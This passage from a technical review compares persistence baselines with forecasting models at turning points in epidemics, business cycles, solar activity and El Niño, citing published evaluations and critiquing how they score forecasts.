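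Of about 15 million forecasts, 9.7 million met the study's completeness rules, and about 9.4 million of those were for counties. Forecasts for states and territories numbered about 280,000. The analysis of phases covered the 50 states and Washington, DC.

The baseline was the hub's last-value forecast, with ranges based on past weekly changes. Seven of 22 teams' models had a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline for states and territories, 11 did nationally, and six did at both levels. The paper's abstract says that most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, but this does not match the state results or the paper's own discussion, which says that few teams did so.

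Lopez and colleagues assigned each target week to a phase by the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Above 1 an epidemic grows, and below 1 it shrinks. The rule was:

- **Rising:** the number was above 1 with a probability of 90 per cent.
- **Falling:** it was below 1 with the same probability.
- **Peak:** the uncertain weeks between a rise and a fall.
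- **Trough:** the uncertain weeks between a fall and a rise.

An uncertain period between two rises counted as part of the rise, and one between two falls as part of the fall. The evaluator therefore has to see what came next before classifying a week as a peak. But the rule covers every week, so a model that repeatedly predicted peaks too early would score worse in the rising phase.

A regression for each team then estimated that team's WIS in each phase at the same average number of cases, because the WIS grows with the size of the numbers being forecast. In absolute terms, all the models had poor scores in December 2020 and January 2021, when case numbers were very high.

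After the adjustment, the baseline did relatively well at peaks. It did worse in rises and falls because it predicts no change, and in troughs because its ranges were too wide. One would expect this pattern from a smooth wave, but it also follows partly from the definition of a peak, which selects weeks when the reproduction number is close to 1. Infections are hardly changing in those weeks, which suits a no-change forecast, at least one week ahead.

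The teams' models often failed to anticipate the turn at the peak. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as increasing if its 50 per cent range lay entirely above the latest value, which implies at least a 75 per cent chance of a rise. Such forecasts were more common for peak weeks than for any other phase, including the rise. Across all phases, though, the most common forecast was stable or uncertain.

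Most teams predicted too few cases at peaks, although several overshot, as a trend forecast does on the example wave. Lopez and colleagues grouped forecasts by target week, so a forecast for a peak could have been made three or four weeks earlier, in the middle of a rise. Such a forecast could correctly predict an increase and still make it too small. The study therefore supports the claim that persistence does relatively well at peaks, but only weakly supports overshooting as the reason.

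### Two cautions about the phase scores

The study compares each model's score in a phase with the baseline's average over all phases. Applied to the table that opens this section, this method makes a clear loss at the peak look like a large improvement. The model's error at the peak is 14 and the baseline's average error is 25, which gives a ratio of 0.56, but dividing by the baseline's own error at the peak gives 1.4. The method also understates the model's improvement in the rise, giving a ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.6.

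Lopez and colleagues report that most models scored better than the baseline's overall average at peaks and troughs, and worse during rises and falls. Because that average covers all phases, the comparison shows which phases were easier to forecast, but not where the models improved on persistence. Two combined forecasts, the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, apparently beat the baseline in every phase. LNQ-ens1 stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it faced fewer turning points than the others.

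The second caution concerns the rises and falls. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline outperformed most teams in these phases only because its ranges were wider. Suppose cases go from 100 to 150, and each forecaster gives a median and one 90 per cent range:

| | Model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 115 | 100 |
| 90% range | 105 to 125 | 50 to 150 |
| Error of the median | 35 | 50 |
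| WIS | 29 | 20 |

The model has the better central forecast because it predicts some rise, but persistence has the better WIS because its range just reaches the outcome, while the model's range misses it by 25. A team in this position needs to widen its ranges rather than change its central forecast. An evaluator can distinguish a poor central forecast from ranges that are too narrow by reporting the absolute error of the median next to the WIS in each phase.

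Many teams were overconfident. One team's 95 per cent ranges contained only 23 per cent of the outcomes, and only LNQ-ens1 reached 90 per cent coverage at the county, state and national levels. Coverage fell below 50 per cent in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind.

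There were also few independent turns. Only two large national waves, the winter 2020–21 wave and the Delta wave, rose and fell within the period. The ensemble's relative scores were similar in neighbouring states, with a Moran's I of 0.36 (values near 0 mean neighbours are unrelated, and values near 1 mean they are very alike). The regressions grouped observations by state but did not account for one wave reaching many states at once, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Leaving out revised figures or outliers hardly changed the results, but these checks do not make up for the small number of turns.

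Forecasts of deaths did better, with most teams beating the baseline. Lopez and colleagues point out that reported cases are an early signal of deaths, while ordinary surveillance data contain no equally clear early signal of cases. This may be the most useful clue to how a model could beat persistence at a peak, because once cases have turned, a model of deaths can predict a turn that deaths do not yet show.

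### Influenza in the United States

In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts submitted to FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. The forecasts covered weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Six of 23 models beat the last-value baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The totals of 23 and 18 include the baseline itself and the challenge's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts.

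CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the baseline beat only nine of 28 contributed models the following year. The evaluation scored the logarithms of the counts, which puts more weight on percentage errors. The table counts only the contributed models and gives both kinds of score where available.

| Season | Models beating the baseline, ordinary WIS | Models beating the baseline, WIS of logarithms |
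|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2023–24 | not given | 19 of 28 |

The improvement after the first season may reflect better models, but the shape of the season probably contributed. In 2022–23, national admissions climbed from about 1,000 a week to 26,600 by early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. Persistence does badly when admissions change this quickly, and the baseline's average WIS was four times as high as in the previous season. A model could therefore gain a large advantage over the baseline during the rise and fall without being any better at the peak.

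One of the five successful models in 2021–22, CEID-Walk, was a random walk, and it beat the official baseline with a relative WIS of 0.93. Lopez and colleagues describe the COVID-19 version as a random walk with a simple method for removing outliers, so it was close to a persistence forecast. A model can therefore beat the official baseline without representing how influenza spreads.

Mathis and colleagues do not give a separate skill score for each phase, but their weekly results show when the forecasts failed. Over the whole 2022–23 season, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained 86 per cent of outcomes one week ahead and 78 per cent four weeks ahead. Coverage fell to 29 per cent for one-week forecasts of the week ending 26 November, during the steep rise, and to 15 per cent for four-week forecasts of the week ending 3 December, close to the peak. Those four-week forecasts were made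 in early November, so their large error at the peak came from underestimating the rise.

From October 2022 to January 2023, only one model, "humanjudgment", had 95 per cent ranges that contained more than 80 per cent of the outcomes. It had not submitted enough forecasts to qualify for the season's ranking.

In 2023–24, coverage was lowest in the week ending 30 December, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50 per cent ranges missed the increase in November and the decline in January. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy again declined during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season. Low coverage means that the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, but it does not establish that persistence would have done better, because the baseline's ranges may have failed in the same weeks.

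Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. No type of model was consistently the best, and the CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience may have helped, but weak teams may also have been more likely to drop out. These main findings concern whole seasons rather than peaks, so they do not show whether experienced teams are better at forecasting turning points.

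### Flat forecasts at an English influenza peak

Kennedy and colleagues come closer to testing flat forecasts at a peak. They reran the five influenza models that the UK agency had used in the 2024–25 season, producing forecasts for every week of it. They then combined the forecasts in every group of three and estimated how much each model improved or worsened the groups that contained it.

The model that did most harm around the peak, in late December and early January, extended a smooth curve fitted to the data, and its forecasts tended to continue the recent growth almost exponentially. A random walk, exponential smoothing and a Gaussian process all helped at the peak. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to the first two models' forecasts being flat and the Gaussian process's forecasts returning towards a constant average.

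A fifth model assumed that admissions would grow at the median rate for the same week in past seasons. This is a climatology of growth rates instead of levels. It did reasonably well over the season but relatively poorly around the peak, probably because the date of the peak varies from year to year. The two best groups of models over the whole season each contained this model and the random walk.

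The pattern matches the example wave, where extending the trend overshoots a peak and a seasonal average misses one that comes early or late. However, the evidence is limited to one national peak, and the models benefited from revised data and end-of-season settings. A flat forecast that improves a group of three may not forecast well alone, since it may help mainly by offsetting two forecasts that are too high.

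The result for exponential smoothing is particularly uncertain. This version included a trend, so its forecasts may not have been flat, and Kennedy and colleagues say elsewhere that these forecasts could be quite poor around the peak. The random walk is the clearer case for persistence.

### More than 10,000 outbreaks

Most of these studies contain only a few national waves. For *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, from smallpox in 1910 to COVID-19 in 2025. They smoothed each series, cut it at the troughs and kept the pieces that lasted 8 to 52 weeks. They then tested 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead and scored them separately before and after each outbreak's peak.

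Exponential smoothing did best before the peak, and a Transformer network called TFT did best after it. Simple feed-forward networks did consistently well in both phases. Again, one overall ranking can hide that the best model changes during an outbreak.

None of the 11 models was a last-value forecast, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any of them beat persistence. Exponential smoothing can produce a nearly flat forecast or follow a trend, and either could explain its success before the peak. The benchmark also doesn't show how the models performed around the peak, because it groups the weeks just before it with the rest of the rise and the weeks just after it with the rest of the decline.

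The way Adiga and colleagues prepared the data may have favoured the networks after the peak. Each piece of data contained essentially one wave, so a network could learn in training that a decline would continue to the end of the outbreak. A real forecaster does not know whether a second wave will interrupt the decline. The pieces also overlapped, because each included four extra weeks at either end, and they chose the training outbreaks at random. A network could therefore have trained on some of the weeks it was tested on, or on the same wave in a neighbouring state. The exponential smoothing model used only data from the current outbreak up to the forecast origin.

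The benchmark's main score is also poorly suited to comparing phases because it divides the WIS by the observed value. A forecast of 10 cases when 2 occur scores 4, while a forecast of 1,000 when 1,250 occur scores only 0.2 (treating both forecasts as single values). The overall averages were 3.3 for TFT and 5.7 for exponential smoothing. Average errors several times the observed value suggest that weeks with very few cases, at the beginning and end of an outbreak, dominated these scores.

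Adiga and colleagues found that most of the outbreaks rose steeply and declined more slowly. As the straight-line example in the previous section showed, this shape increases the relative advantage of persistence over trend extrapolation at the peak.

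## Business cycles, solar activity and El Niño: where persistence was hard to beat and where it was not

Persistence should do well near a turning point if the cycle causes most of the movement in a series and the forecast horizon covers a good part of the cycle. Epidemics often meet both conditions, but other series may not. The American economy grows as well as fluctuates, and solar activity varies far more from week to week than the eleven-year cycle can explain. El Niño is more like an epidemic, but it tends to peak at the same time of year.

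### Business cycles

Zarnowitz tested four mechanical rules on yearly American data for 1953 to 1963. The data were gross national product (GNP, the value of what the country's residents produce in a year) and an index of industrial production. The table gives the RMSE of each rule.

| Rule | GNP, billion dollars | Industrial production, index points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.60 | 10.58 |
| Same change | 19.34 | 11.78 |
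| Average past change | 15.31 | 9.91 |
| Regression on the last five quarters | 15.39 | 9.61 |

The same-change forecast had a 21 per cent smaller error than the no-change forecast for GNP, but an 11 per cent larger one for industrial production. Zarnowitz attributed the difference to how the two series grew and fluctuated. GNP grew steadily, so a no-change forecast was usually too low. Industrial production grew less steadily and fluctuated more, so repeating the last change added more error at turning points than it removed during growth. Spending on plant and equipment had even less trend, and the same-change forecast was the worst of the four for that series.

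GNP rose by about 20 billion dollars a year, and the rules started from third-quarter figures, on average three and a half quarters before the quarters they predicted. A no-change forecast would therefore be about 17.5 billion too low on average, and this bias accounts for half of its MSE. Adding the average past change removes most of the bias but increases the error when output falls, because the forecast then misses by the fall plus the usual growth. Zarnowitz found large errors for this rule in the recession years 1954 and 1958.

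These are averages over eleven years, so they support his claim about turning points only indirectly. But they show that growth can outweigh any advantage persistence has at turning points.

Professional forecasters did much better than a no-change forecast. Their RMSE-based skill relative to that baseline ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 across eight sets of GNP forecasts. Zarnowitz also correlated predicted with actual yearly changes, which shows what the forecasters added to the mechanical rules.

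| Forecast | GNP | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of professional forecasts | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Average past change | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Regression on the last five quarters | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The forecasters were better at telling strong years from weak ones. But the set of forecasts with a correlation of 0.64 for GNP still had a 9 per cent larger RMSE than forecasting the average past change, probably because it consistently underestimated growth.

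Forecasters usually made their predictions late in the preceding year. Zarnowitz found that someone who knew only the first one or two quarters of the new year, and assumed no change after that, could produce a similar record, so the high correlations do not mean that anyone could predict a full year ahead. Beyond nine to twelve months, the professional forecasts were worse than some of the extrapolations.

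The forecasters' advantage also depended on how recent the baseline's starting value was. For industrial production, their skill relative to a no-change forecast was 0.44 to 0.56 when the baseline started from the third-quarter value. But by the end of the year, they usually knew the October figure and sometimes the November one. When the baseline started from the November figure, their skill fell to between 0.20 and 0.35.

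Zarnowitz, in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* (1992), reported that forecasters made their largest errors at turning points and in downturns. Real GNP fell in 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, but 8 of the 10 forecasts he had for those years predicted a rise. Each of those eight must have been less accurate than a forecast of no change from the same starting level.

This comparison is an example of the forecaster's dilemma, because it includes only years in which output fell. In the more common years of growth, predicting a rise was the better choice.

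Zarnowitz's review also includes a Bayesian vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several economic series from their own and one another's past values. Between 1970 and 1983, it was often more accurate than the econometric forecasters within two quarters of a turn. Inflation forecasts lagged behind major turns in inflation, much as simple extrapolations would. In a comment on the review, Allen Sinai blamed smoothing for forecasts that understate both upswings and downswings. The data are seasonally adjusted, models smooth them further, and forecasters then smooth the models' results. Some smoothing is reasonable, however, in forecasts judged on squared error.

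This evidence is more than thirty years old, and all four downturns began before 1975. It is a good reason to include a no-change forecast as a baseline when judging recession forecasts, but it cannot show how today's forecasters would compare with that baseline.

### Solar wind

The number of sunspots rises and falls over about eleven years. The solar wind varies over a shorter period, as the Sun rotates. Coronal holes, which are cooler and thinner regions of the Sun's outer atmosphere, emit fast streams that sweep past the Earth every 27 days. Some holes last as long as twelve rotations.

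Owens, Challen and colleagues (2013), in *A 27 day persistence model of near-Earth solar wind conditions*, tested a forecast that repeats the value from one solar rotation earlier. They used hourly measurements from 1963 to 2012 and classed sunspot numbers below 50 as solar minimum and those above 50 as solar maximum. The table gives the forecast's squared-error skill relative to random draws from the whole record.

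| Quantity | All years | Solar minimum | Solar maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| North–south magnetic field | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Random draws are an easy baseline to beat because their MSE is about twice that of the long-run mean, the same as for persistence at zero autocorrelation. A skill of 0.5 against them therefore means roughly a tie with the mean. By that standard, persistence of wind speed was more accurate than climatology at solar minimum and less accurate at solar maximum, assuming that the speed varies about as much in both phases.

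The north–south magnetic field matters most for magnetic storms, but its correlation with the value one solar rotation earlier was only 0.007. Owens and colleagues attribute persistence's apparent skill at solar minimum to the random draws it was compared with, which vary too much for a quiet Sun.

They also compared persistence with early versions of three physics-based models for 1995 to 2003. All three start from maps of the Sun's surface magnetic field. WSA uses empirical rules to turn the field into wind speeds, WSA-Enlil adds a simulation of the wind's journey to the Earth, and CORHEL simulates the Sun's outer atmosphere as well. The second column of the table gives squared-error skill for wind speed. The other columns are based on counts of fast streams, defined as streams that last at least two days and are at least 100 kilometres per second faster than the wind before them. The threat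 score is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms.

| Forecast | Skill against persistence | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-day persistence | 0 | 209 | 61 | 71 | 0.61 |
| WSA | 0.11 | 163 | 105 | 31 | 0.55 |
| WSA-Enlil | −0.01 | 110 | 156 | 20 | 0.38 |
| CORHEL | −0.42 | 146 | 122 | 34 | 0.48 |

Persistence was among the better forecasts of wind speed until 1998, when the Sun became more active and its skill fell slightly below that of WSA and WSA-Enlil. That is still respectable, because persistence forecasts 27 days ahead and the physics models only two to five. Small differences in the skill column mean little, because the published errors are about a quarter smaller than the paper's own correlations and standard deviations imply.

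Persistence has a clearer advantage when forecasts are scored by counting fast streams. Over the longer record from 1963 to 2012, its threat score was 0.67 at solar minimum and 0.63 at solar maximum, a much smaller drop than in squared-error skill. One reason is that squared error penalises a mistimed stream twice, once when the forecast stream fails to arrive and again when the real one does, but penalises a forecast with no stream only once. In an extreme case, WSA always predicted zero for the north–south magnetic field and still had a much lower squared error than persistence.

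Persistence fails when an event happens only once. In December 2001 a coronal mass ejection, a large eruption of solar material, produced solar wind of about 900 kilometres per second. A persistence forecast missed it and then wrongly predicted a repeat 27 days later. Such eruptions cause most magnetic storms at solar maximum, while recurring streams of solar wind cause most of them in the declining phase and at solar minimum.

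These results qualify the claim that persistence does well at a peak. The sunspot cycle is flat at its maximum, but 27 days is less than one per cent of the eleven-year cycle. On a smooth eleven-year wave, persistence over 27 days would miss by at most 4 per cent of the amplitude even in the steepest part of the rise, so the flat top can reduce the error very little. The error at this horizon depends mainly on how much the Sun changes from one rotation to the next, and it changes most at solar maximum.

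The flat top would matter more for a forecast of yearly average activity one year ahead. On the same smooth wave, a persistence forecast made at the peak would miss by 16 per cent of the amplitude, and one made in mid-rise would miss by up to 56 per cent. Persistence can therefore do well in one phase of a cycle at one horizon and badly in the same phase at another.

The 27-day value is still a useful input to learned forecasters. *Forecasting High-Speed Solar Wind Streams from Solar Images* (Collin, Shprits and colleagues, 2024) describes a polynomial regression that combines it with the size and position of coronal holes. For forecasts four days ahead, the regression had an RMSE of 68.1 kilometres per second over 2010 to 2019, lower than that of more complex neural networks. The RMSE rose to 80.3 in a simulated operational test on 2020 to 2023, when the next solar cycle was rising. Both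 tests left out coronal mass ejections and the rotation after each one, which excluded many of the cases where persistence fails.

### Solar flares

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. M-class flares can disrupt radio on the sunlit side of the Earth, and X-class flares are at least ten times as strong as the weakest M-class ones. The US Space Weather Prediction Center publishes the probability of each class for each of the next three days. Its forecasters start from the past flare rate for each type of sunspot group, which is a form of climatology, and adjust it using their judgement.

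Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked the center's flare probabilities on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 of those days and X-class flares on 254. The persistence baseline predicted a flare for the next day if one had occurred that day. The climatology baseline used the past frequency of flares for the same sunspot number and number of days since the last flare. Another baseline averaged the simple methods, including small statistical models.

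The table gives the scores for forecasts made one day ahead. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flare day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen quiet day. For the threat score, Camporeale and Berger counted a probability of at least 50 per cent as a prediction of a flare.

| Forecast | M: Brier | M: AUC | M: threat score | X: Brier | X: AUC | X: threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
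| Official | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Climatology | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Average of baselines | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The official forecasts do not outperform these baselines on threat scores, but they have the best Brier score and AUC for both classes. Camporeale and Berger nevertheless conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform the baselines. They discount the Brier score because quiet days dominate it, but that is a reason to compare it with a baseline rather than ignore it. A constant forecast of 21 per cent, the overall M-class frequency, would have a Brier score of 0.163. Relative to that forecast, the official probabilities have a skill of about 0.33 and persistence has a skill of −0.10.

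The 50 per cent threshold also puts the official forecasts at a disadvantage. Even on the day after an X-class flare, the chance of another is only about 20 per cent, so a good forecaster would seldom give a probability above 50 per cent. The official forecasts predicted 8 per cent of X-class flare days at that threshold.

Camporeale and Berger therefore repeated the test with the threshold that maximised each method's true skill statistic, which is the share of flare days with an alarm minus the share of quiet days with one. An alarm on a day with flare probability p adds p to the expected hits and 1 − p to the expected false alarms. After dividing these by the numbers of flare days and quiet days, the alarm improves the statistic whenever p is above the overall frequency of flares, so a well-calibrated forecast should have its best threshold near that frequency. For M-class flares the frequency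 is 21 per cent, and the official forecasts' best threshold is 20 per cent. Camporeale and Berger instead expect a well-calibrated forecast to have a best threshold near 50 per cent, so they treat this low threshold, and the 5 per cent threshold for X-class flares, as a sign of poor calibration.

With these thresholds, the official forecasts had a true skill statistic of 0.58 for M-class flares, compared with 0.46 for persistence and 0.56 for the average of baselines. For X-class flares the figures were 0.61, 0.19 and 0.45. The official forecasts beat persistence as probabilities, especially for X-class flares, but for M-class flares they barely beat an average of very simple methods.

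Persistence always misses the first flare after a quiet spell, because it predicts another quiet day. X-class flares occurred on 66 of the 7,058 days that followed more than 30 days without one. With a 5 per cent threshold, the official forecasts correctly predicted flares on 56 of those 66 days, but also gave 1,257 false alarms.

An X-class flare followed only 4.3 per cent of those alarms, and Camporeale and Berger consider the forecasts too unreliable for protecting astronauts. But the alarms did contain information, because a flare was about 25 times as likely after an alarm as on a day without one, when the rate was 0.17 per cent. The alarms' usefulness depends on how much harm false alarms and missed flares cause.

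The opposite problem arises after a flare, when people need to know whether it is safe to resume work. In the three days after X-class flares, the official forecasts raised an alarm on 576 of the 614 days that turned out quiet. This, too, is partly due to the 5 per cent threshold. A flare occurred on about 20 per cent of all days in this group, so nearly every sensible probability would exceed the threshold.

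### Solar radio flux

Satellite operators need forecasts of F10.7, the Sun's radio emission at a wavelength of 10.7 centimetres. It tracks the ultraviolet light that heats the upper atmosphere, which then expands and slows satellites in low orbits. *Short- and Multi-Horizon F10.7 Forecasting Using Elastic Net Regression* (Anil, Tzamali and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties: F10.7 persists strongly from day to day, and its rapid increases are hard to anticipate.

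Wang, Abduallah and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Predictions of F10.7 and F30 Solar Indices with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network, SINet, on data from 1957 to 2008 to forecast up to 60 days ahead from the last 30 daily values. At 60 days, its RMSE was 16.3 solar flux units over 2009 to 2021 but 26.5 in 2014, the year of solar maximum, and its average percentage error rose from 10.2 to 14.5 per cent. Another network had a higher RMSE in 2014, at 31.3 units.

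Wang and colleagues compared SINet with the statistical model ARIMA and four kinds of neural network, but not with persistence. One day ahead, SINet's average percentage error was 2.3 per cent and ARIMA's was 2.4. The missing baseline matters because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, SINet's forecasts largely repeat the previous solar rotation, which a 27-day persistence forecast also does without any training.

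The SINet study suggests why active periods are hard to forecast. In early September 2017 a new sunspot region grew unusually fast and produced a series of large flares, and SINet's errors rose while the region was most active. The previous 30 days of data contain little warning of a region that has not yet emerged, which would be a problem for persistence too.

Official forecasts give a longer year-by-year record. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *10.7 cm Solar Flux Forecast Verification* measures skill against each year's average. The table covers forecasts made seven days ahead in six of those years.

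| Year | Phase of the solar cycle | Average flux | Forecast RMSE | Standard deviation of flux | Skill against the year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Near maximum | 214 | 36.1 | 34.5 | −0.10 |
| 1992 | Falling | 151 | 27.3 | 42.7 | 0.59 |
| 1996 | Minimum | 72 | 5.7 | 5.4 | −0.10 |
| 1997 | Rising | 81 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 0.52 |
| 2000 | Near maximum | 180 | 30.8 | 28.7 | −0.16 |
| 2011 | Rising | 113 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 0.51 |

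Between 1989 and 2013, the seven-day skill was negative only in 1989, 1996, 2000 and 2008, all near a peak or trough of the solar cycle. The errors were about six times as large at the peaks as in 1996. Much of the pattern in skill comes from the baseline, which is the year's average flux. When the cycle is rising or falling, the flux moves well away from that average, making it easier to beat than near a peak or trough, when the flux stays much closer to it. The comparison also unfairly favors the baseline, because nobody knows a year's average until the year is over.

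The lowest score, −0.85 in 2008, may be partly due to a clerical error. Skill that year was still 0.07 at six days ahead, but the MSE doubled between six and seven days. A single forecast about 63 units too low, such as 7 typed instead of 70, would account for nearly all of the increase.

The yearly scores contain no persistence baseline. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *10.7 Solar Flux Forecast Skill Plot* compares the official forecasts with the previous day's value, the value 27 days earlier and a 30-day average, but it pools the years 1989 to 2006 and separates the results only by horizon. *A Deep Learning Approach to Space Weather Proxy Forecasting for Orbital Prediction* (Stevenson, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2020) found that a neural network called N-BEATS systematically beat persistence for F10.7 at horizons of up to 27 days. That overall result does not show whether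 the gain is larger or smaller at solar maximum.

### El Niño and the spring barrier

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Forecasters usually track both by how far the sea-surface temperature in a region called Niño-3.4 departs from normal for the time of year. A persistence forecast assumes that this departure will stay constant.

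The time of year matters because most events peak in the northern winter. During the preceding summer and autumn, warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water spread east. Because of this feedback, an event that is well under way by autumn is likely to last into winter. This favours persistence, as does the slow change in temperature near the peak.

In spring, most El Niño and La Niña events are fading and the link between ocean and atmosphere is weaker. Small disturbances can decide whether the Pacific stays neutral or a new event begins, so February's departure from average is little help in predicting August's. Climate scientists call this drop in forecast accuracy the spring predictability barrier. It affects a six-month forecast made in January for July, but not one made in June for December.

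Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a stricter baseline for such forecasts. ENSO-CLIPER uses a separate set of regressions for each starting month to predict the temperature from its recent values and trends and those of related measures. It therefore contains more than the blend of climatology and persistence described earlier. The regressions reflect how past events typically developed but contain no physics.

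The table shows Knaff and Landsea's estimates, from past data, of the percentage of variance in Niño-3.4 temperature that each method explained at its best time of year.

| Months ahead | Persistence | ENSO-CLIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 92 | 92 |
| 3 to 5 | 77 | 85 |
| 6 to 8 | 50 | 64 |
| 9 to 11 | 17 | 41 |
| 12 to 14 | 6 | 36 |

Persistence is nearly as good as the regressions for the first few months. Its skill drops sharply at about nine months, when almost any forecast period includes a spring. ENSO-CLIPER loses less skill because it can predict the usual decline after a winter peak.

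The El Niño of 1997–98 was the first major event that many groups forecast as it happened. *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared twelve other models with ENSO-CLIPER. Some were statistical and others simulated the ocean and atmosphere. The table gives the RMSE in degrees Celsius for Niño-3.4 forecasts made six to eight months ahead.

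| Forecast | Onset, early 1997 | Decay, spring and summer 1998 | Whole event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.43 | 2.73 | 2.06 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| US weather service's climate model | 0.22 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Canonical correlation analysis (statistical) | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The persistence error was six times as large during the decay as at the onset. The ratio depends on how the seasons are divided. With another division, the error was 1.21 degrees at the onset and 1.98 degrees during the decay. With both divisions, persistence did worst when it carried a very strong winter event into the following spring and summer.

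The weather service's climate model beat ENSO-CLIPER by 31 per cent at the onset, but had more than three times ENSO-CLIPER's error during the decay. Over the whole event, none of the twelve models beat ENSO-CLIPER in forecasts made up to eight months ahead. Two statistical models beat it by more than 5 per cent at nine to fourteen months ahead. At six to eleven months ahead, no method predicted even half of the peak warming.

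Over the whole event, the climate model beat persistence, with a skill of 0.46, but did slightly worse than ENSO-CLIPER, with a skill of −0.05. Landsea and Knaff argue that persistence is much too easy a standard for El Niño, and they are right about forecasts that cross a spring. However, their test covers only one event, with seven forecasts at each horizon and only two each for the onset and the decay.

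National weather services nevertheless predicted the winter effects of this El Niño half a year ahead. Landsea and Knaff attribute this to the tendency of El Niño events to persist into winter. Once the warming was established in mid-1997, the services could expect a wet winter in the southern United States without an accurate forecast of the warming's size.

Learned models have since extended the useful horizon, but their results still show the barrier. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) presents a network called CTEFNet. Its forecasts for June to December have a correlation above 0.5 with the outcome more than 20 months ahead, compared with 16 months for March to May. Across all seasons, the correlation stays above 0.7 for 12 months, which corresponds to about 49 per cent of the variance. ENSO-CLIPER explained 36 to 41 per cent around that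 horizon even at its best time of year, so CTEFNet appears clearly better, although the two tests cover different years. Correlation also does not measure errors in the size of an event, which were the main failure in 1997.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used a group of neural networks to forecast the state of the Pacific and estimate each forecast's uncertainty. Forecasts started in winter were accurate for the first few months, but when an El Niño was under way, their accuracy then fell rapidly through spring. Forecasting was hardest from neutral conditions. The paper also notes that El Niño has a shorter persistence timescale than La Niña. Persistence should therefore be a stronger baseline during La Niña.

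*Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) predicts only whether the Pacific will be in El Niño, La Niña or a neutral state. Four to six months ahead, its forecasts were weakest for June to August, which start in winter or early spring and so have to cross the spring predictability barrier. Skill dropped much less than it does for forecasts of the temperature itself, perhaps because a forecast can miss the temperature and still get the category right.

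*Interpretable Cross-Sphere Multiscale Deep Learning Predicts ENSO Skilfully Beyond 2 Years* (2025) reports that another network, PTSTnet, improved on an earlier deep-learning model, with the largest gains for the seasons from late spring to autumn. This suggests that some of the accuracy earlier models lost in spring could have been kept. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) still finds lower accuracy for spring months and suggests that the training data may contain few or no examples that are clearly predictable far ahead.

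### Strong and weak phases compared

| Field | Horizon | Persistence baseline | Phase where persistence was strongest | Phase where persistence was weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American output | Next year | Latest level | Downturns, when most forecasters predicted a rise | Steady growth |
| Solar wind speed | 27 days | Value one solar rotation earlier | Solar minimum | Solar maximum |
| Solar flares | 1 to 3 days | Flare tomorrow if there was one today | Active spells with M-class flares on successive days | First flare after a long quiet spell |
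| Solar radio flux (F10.7) | Up to 27 days | Persistence, scored over all phases together | Not established | Not established |
| El Niño | 3 to 8 months | Latest departure from normal | From autumn into the winter peak | From winter across spring, especially after a strong event |
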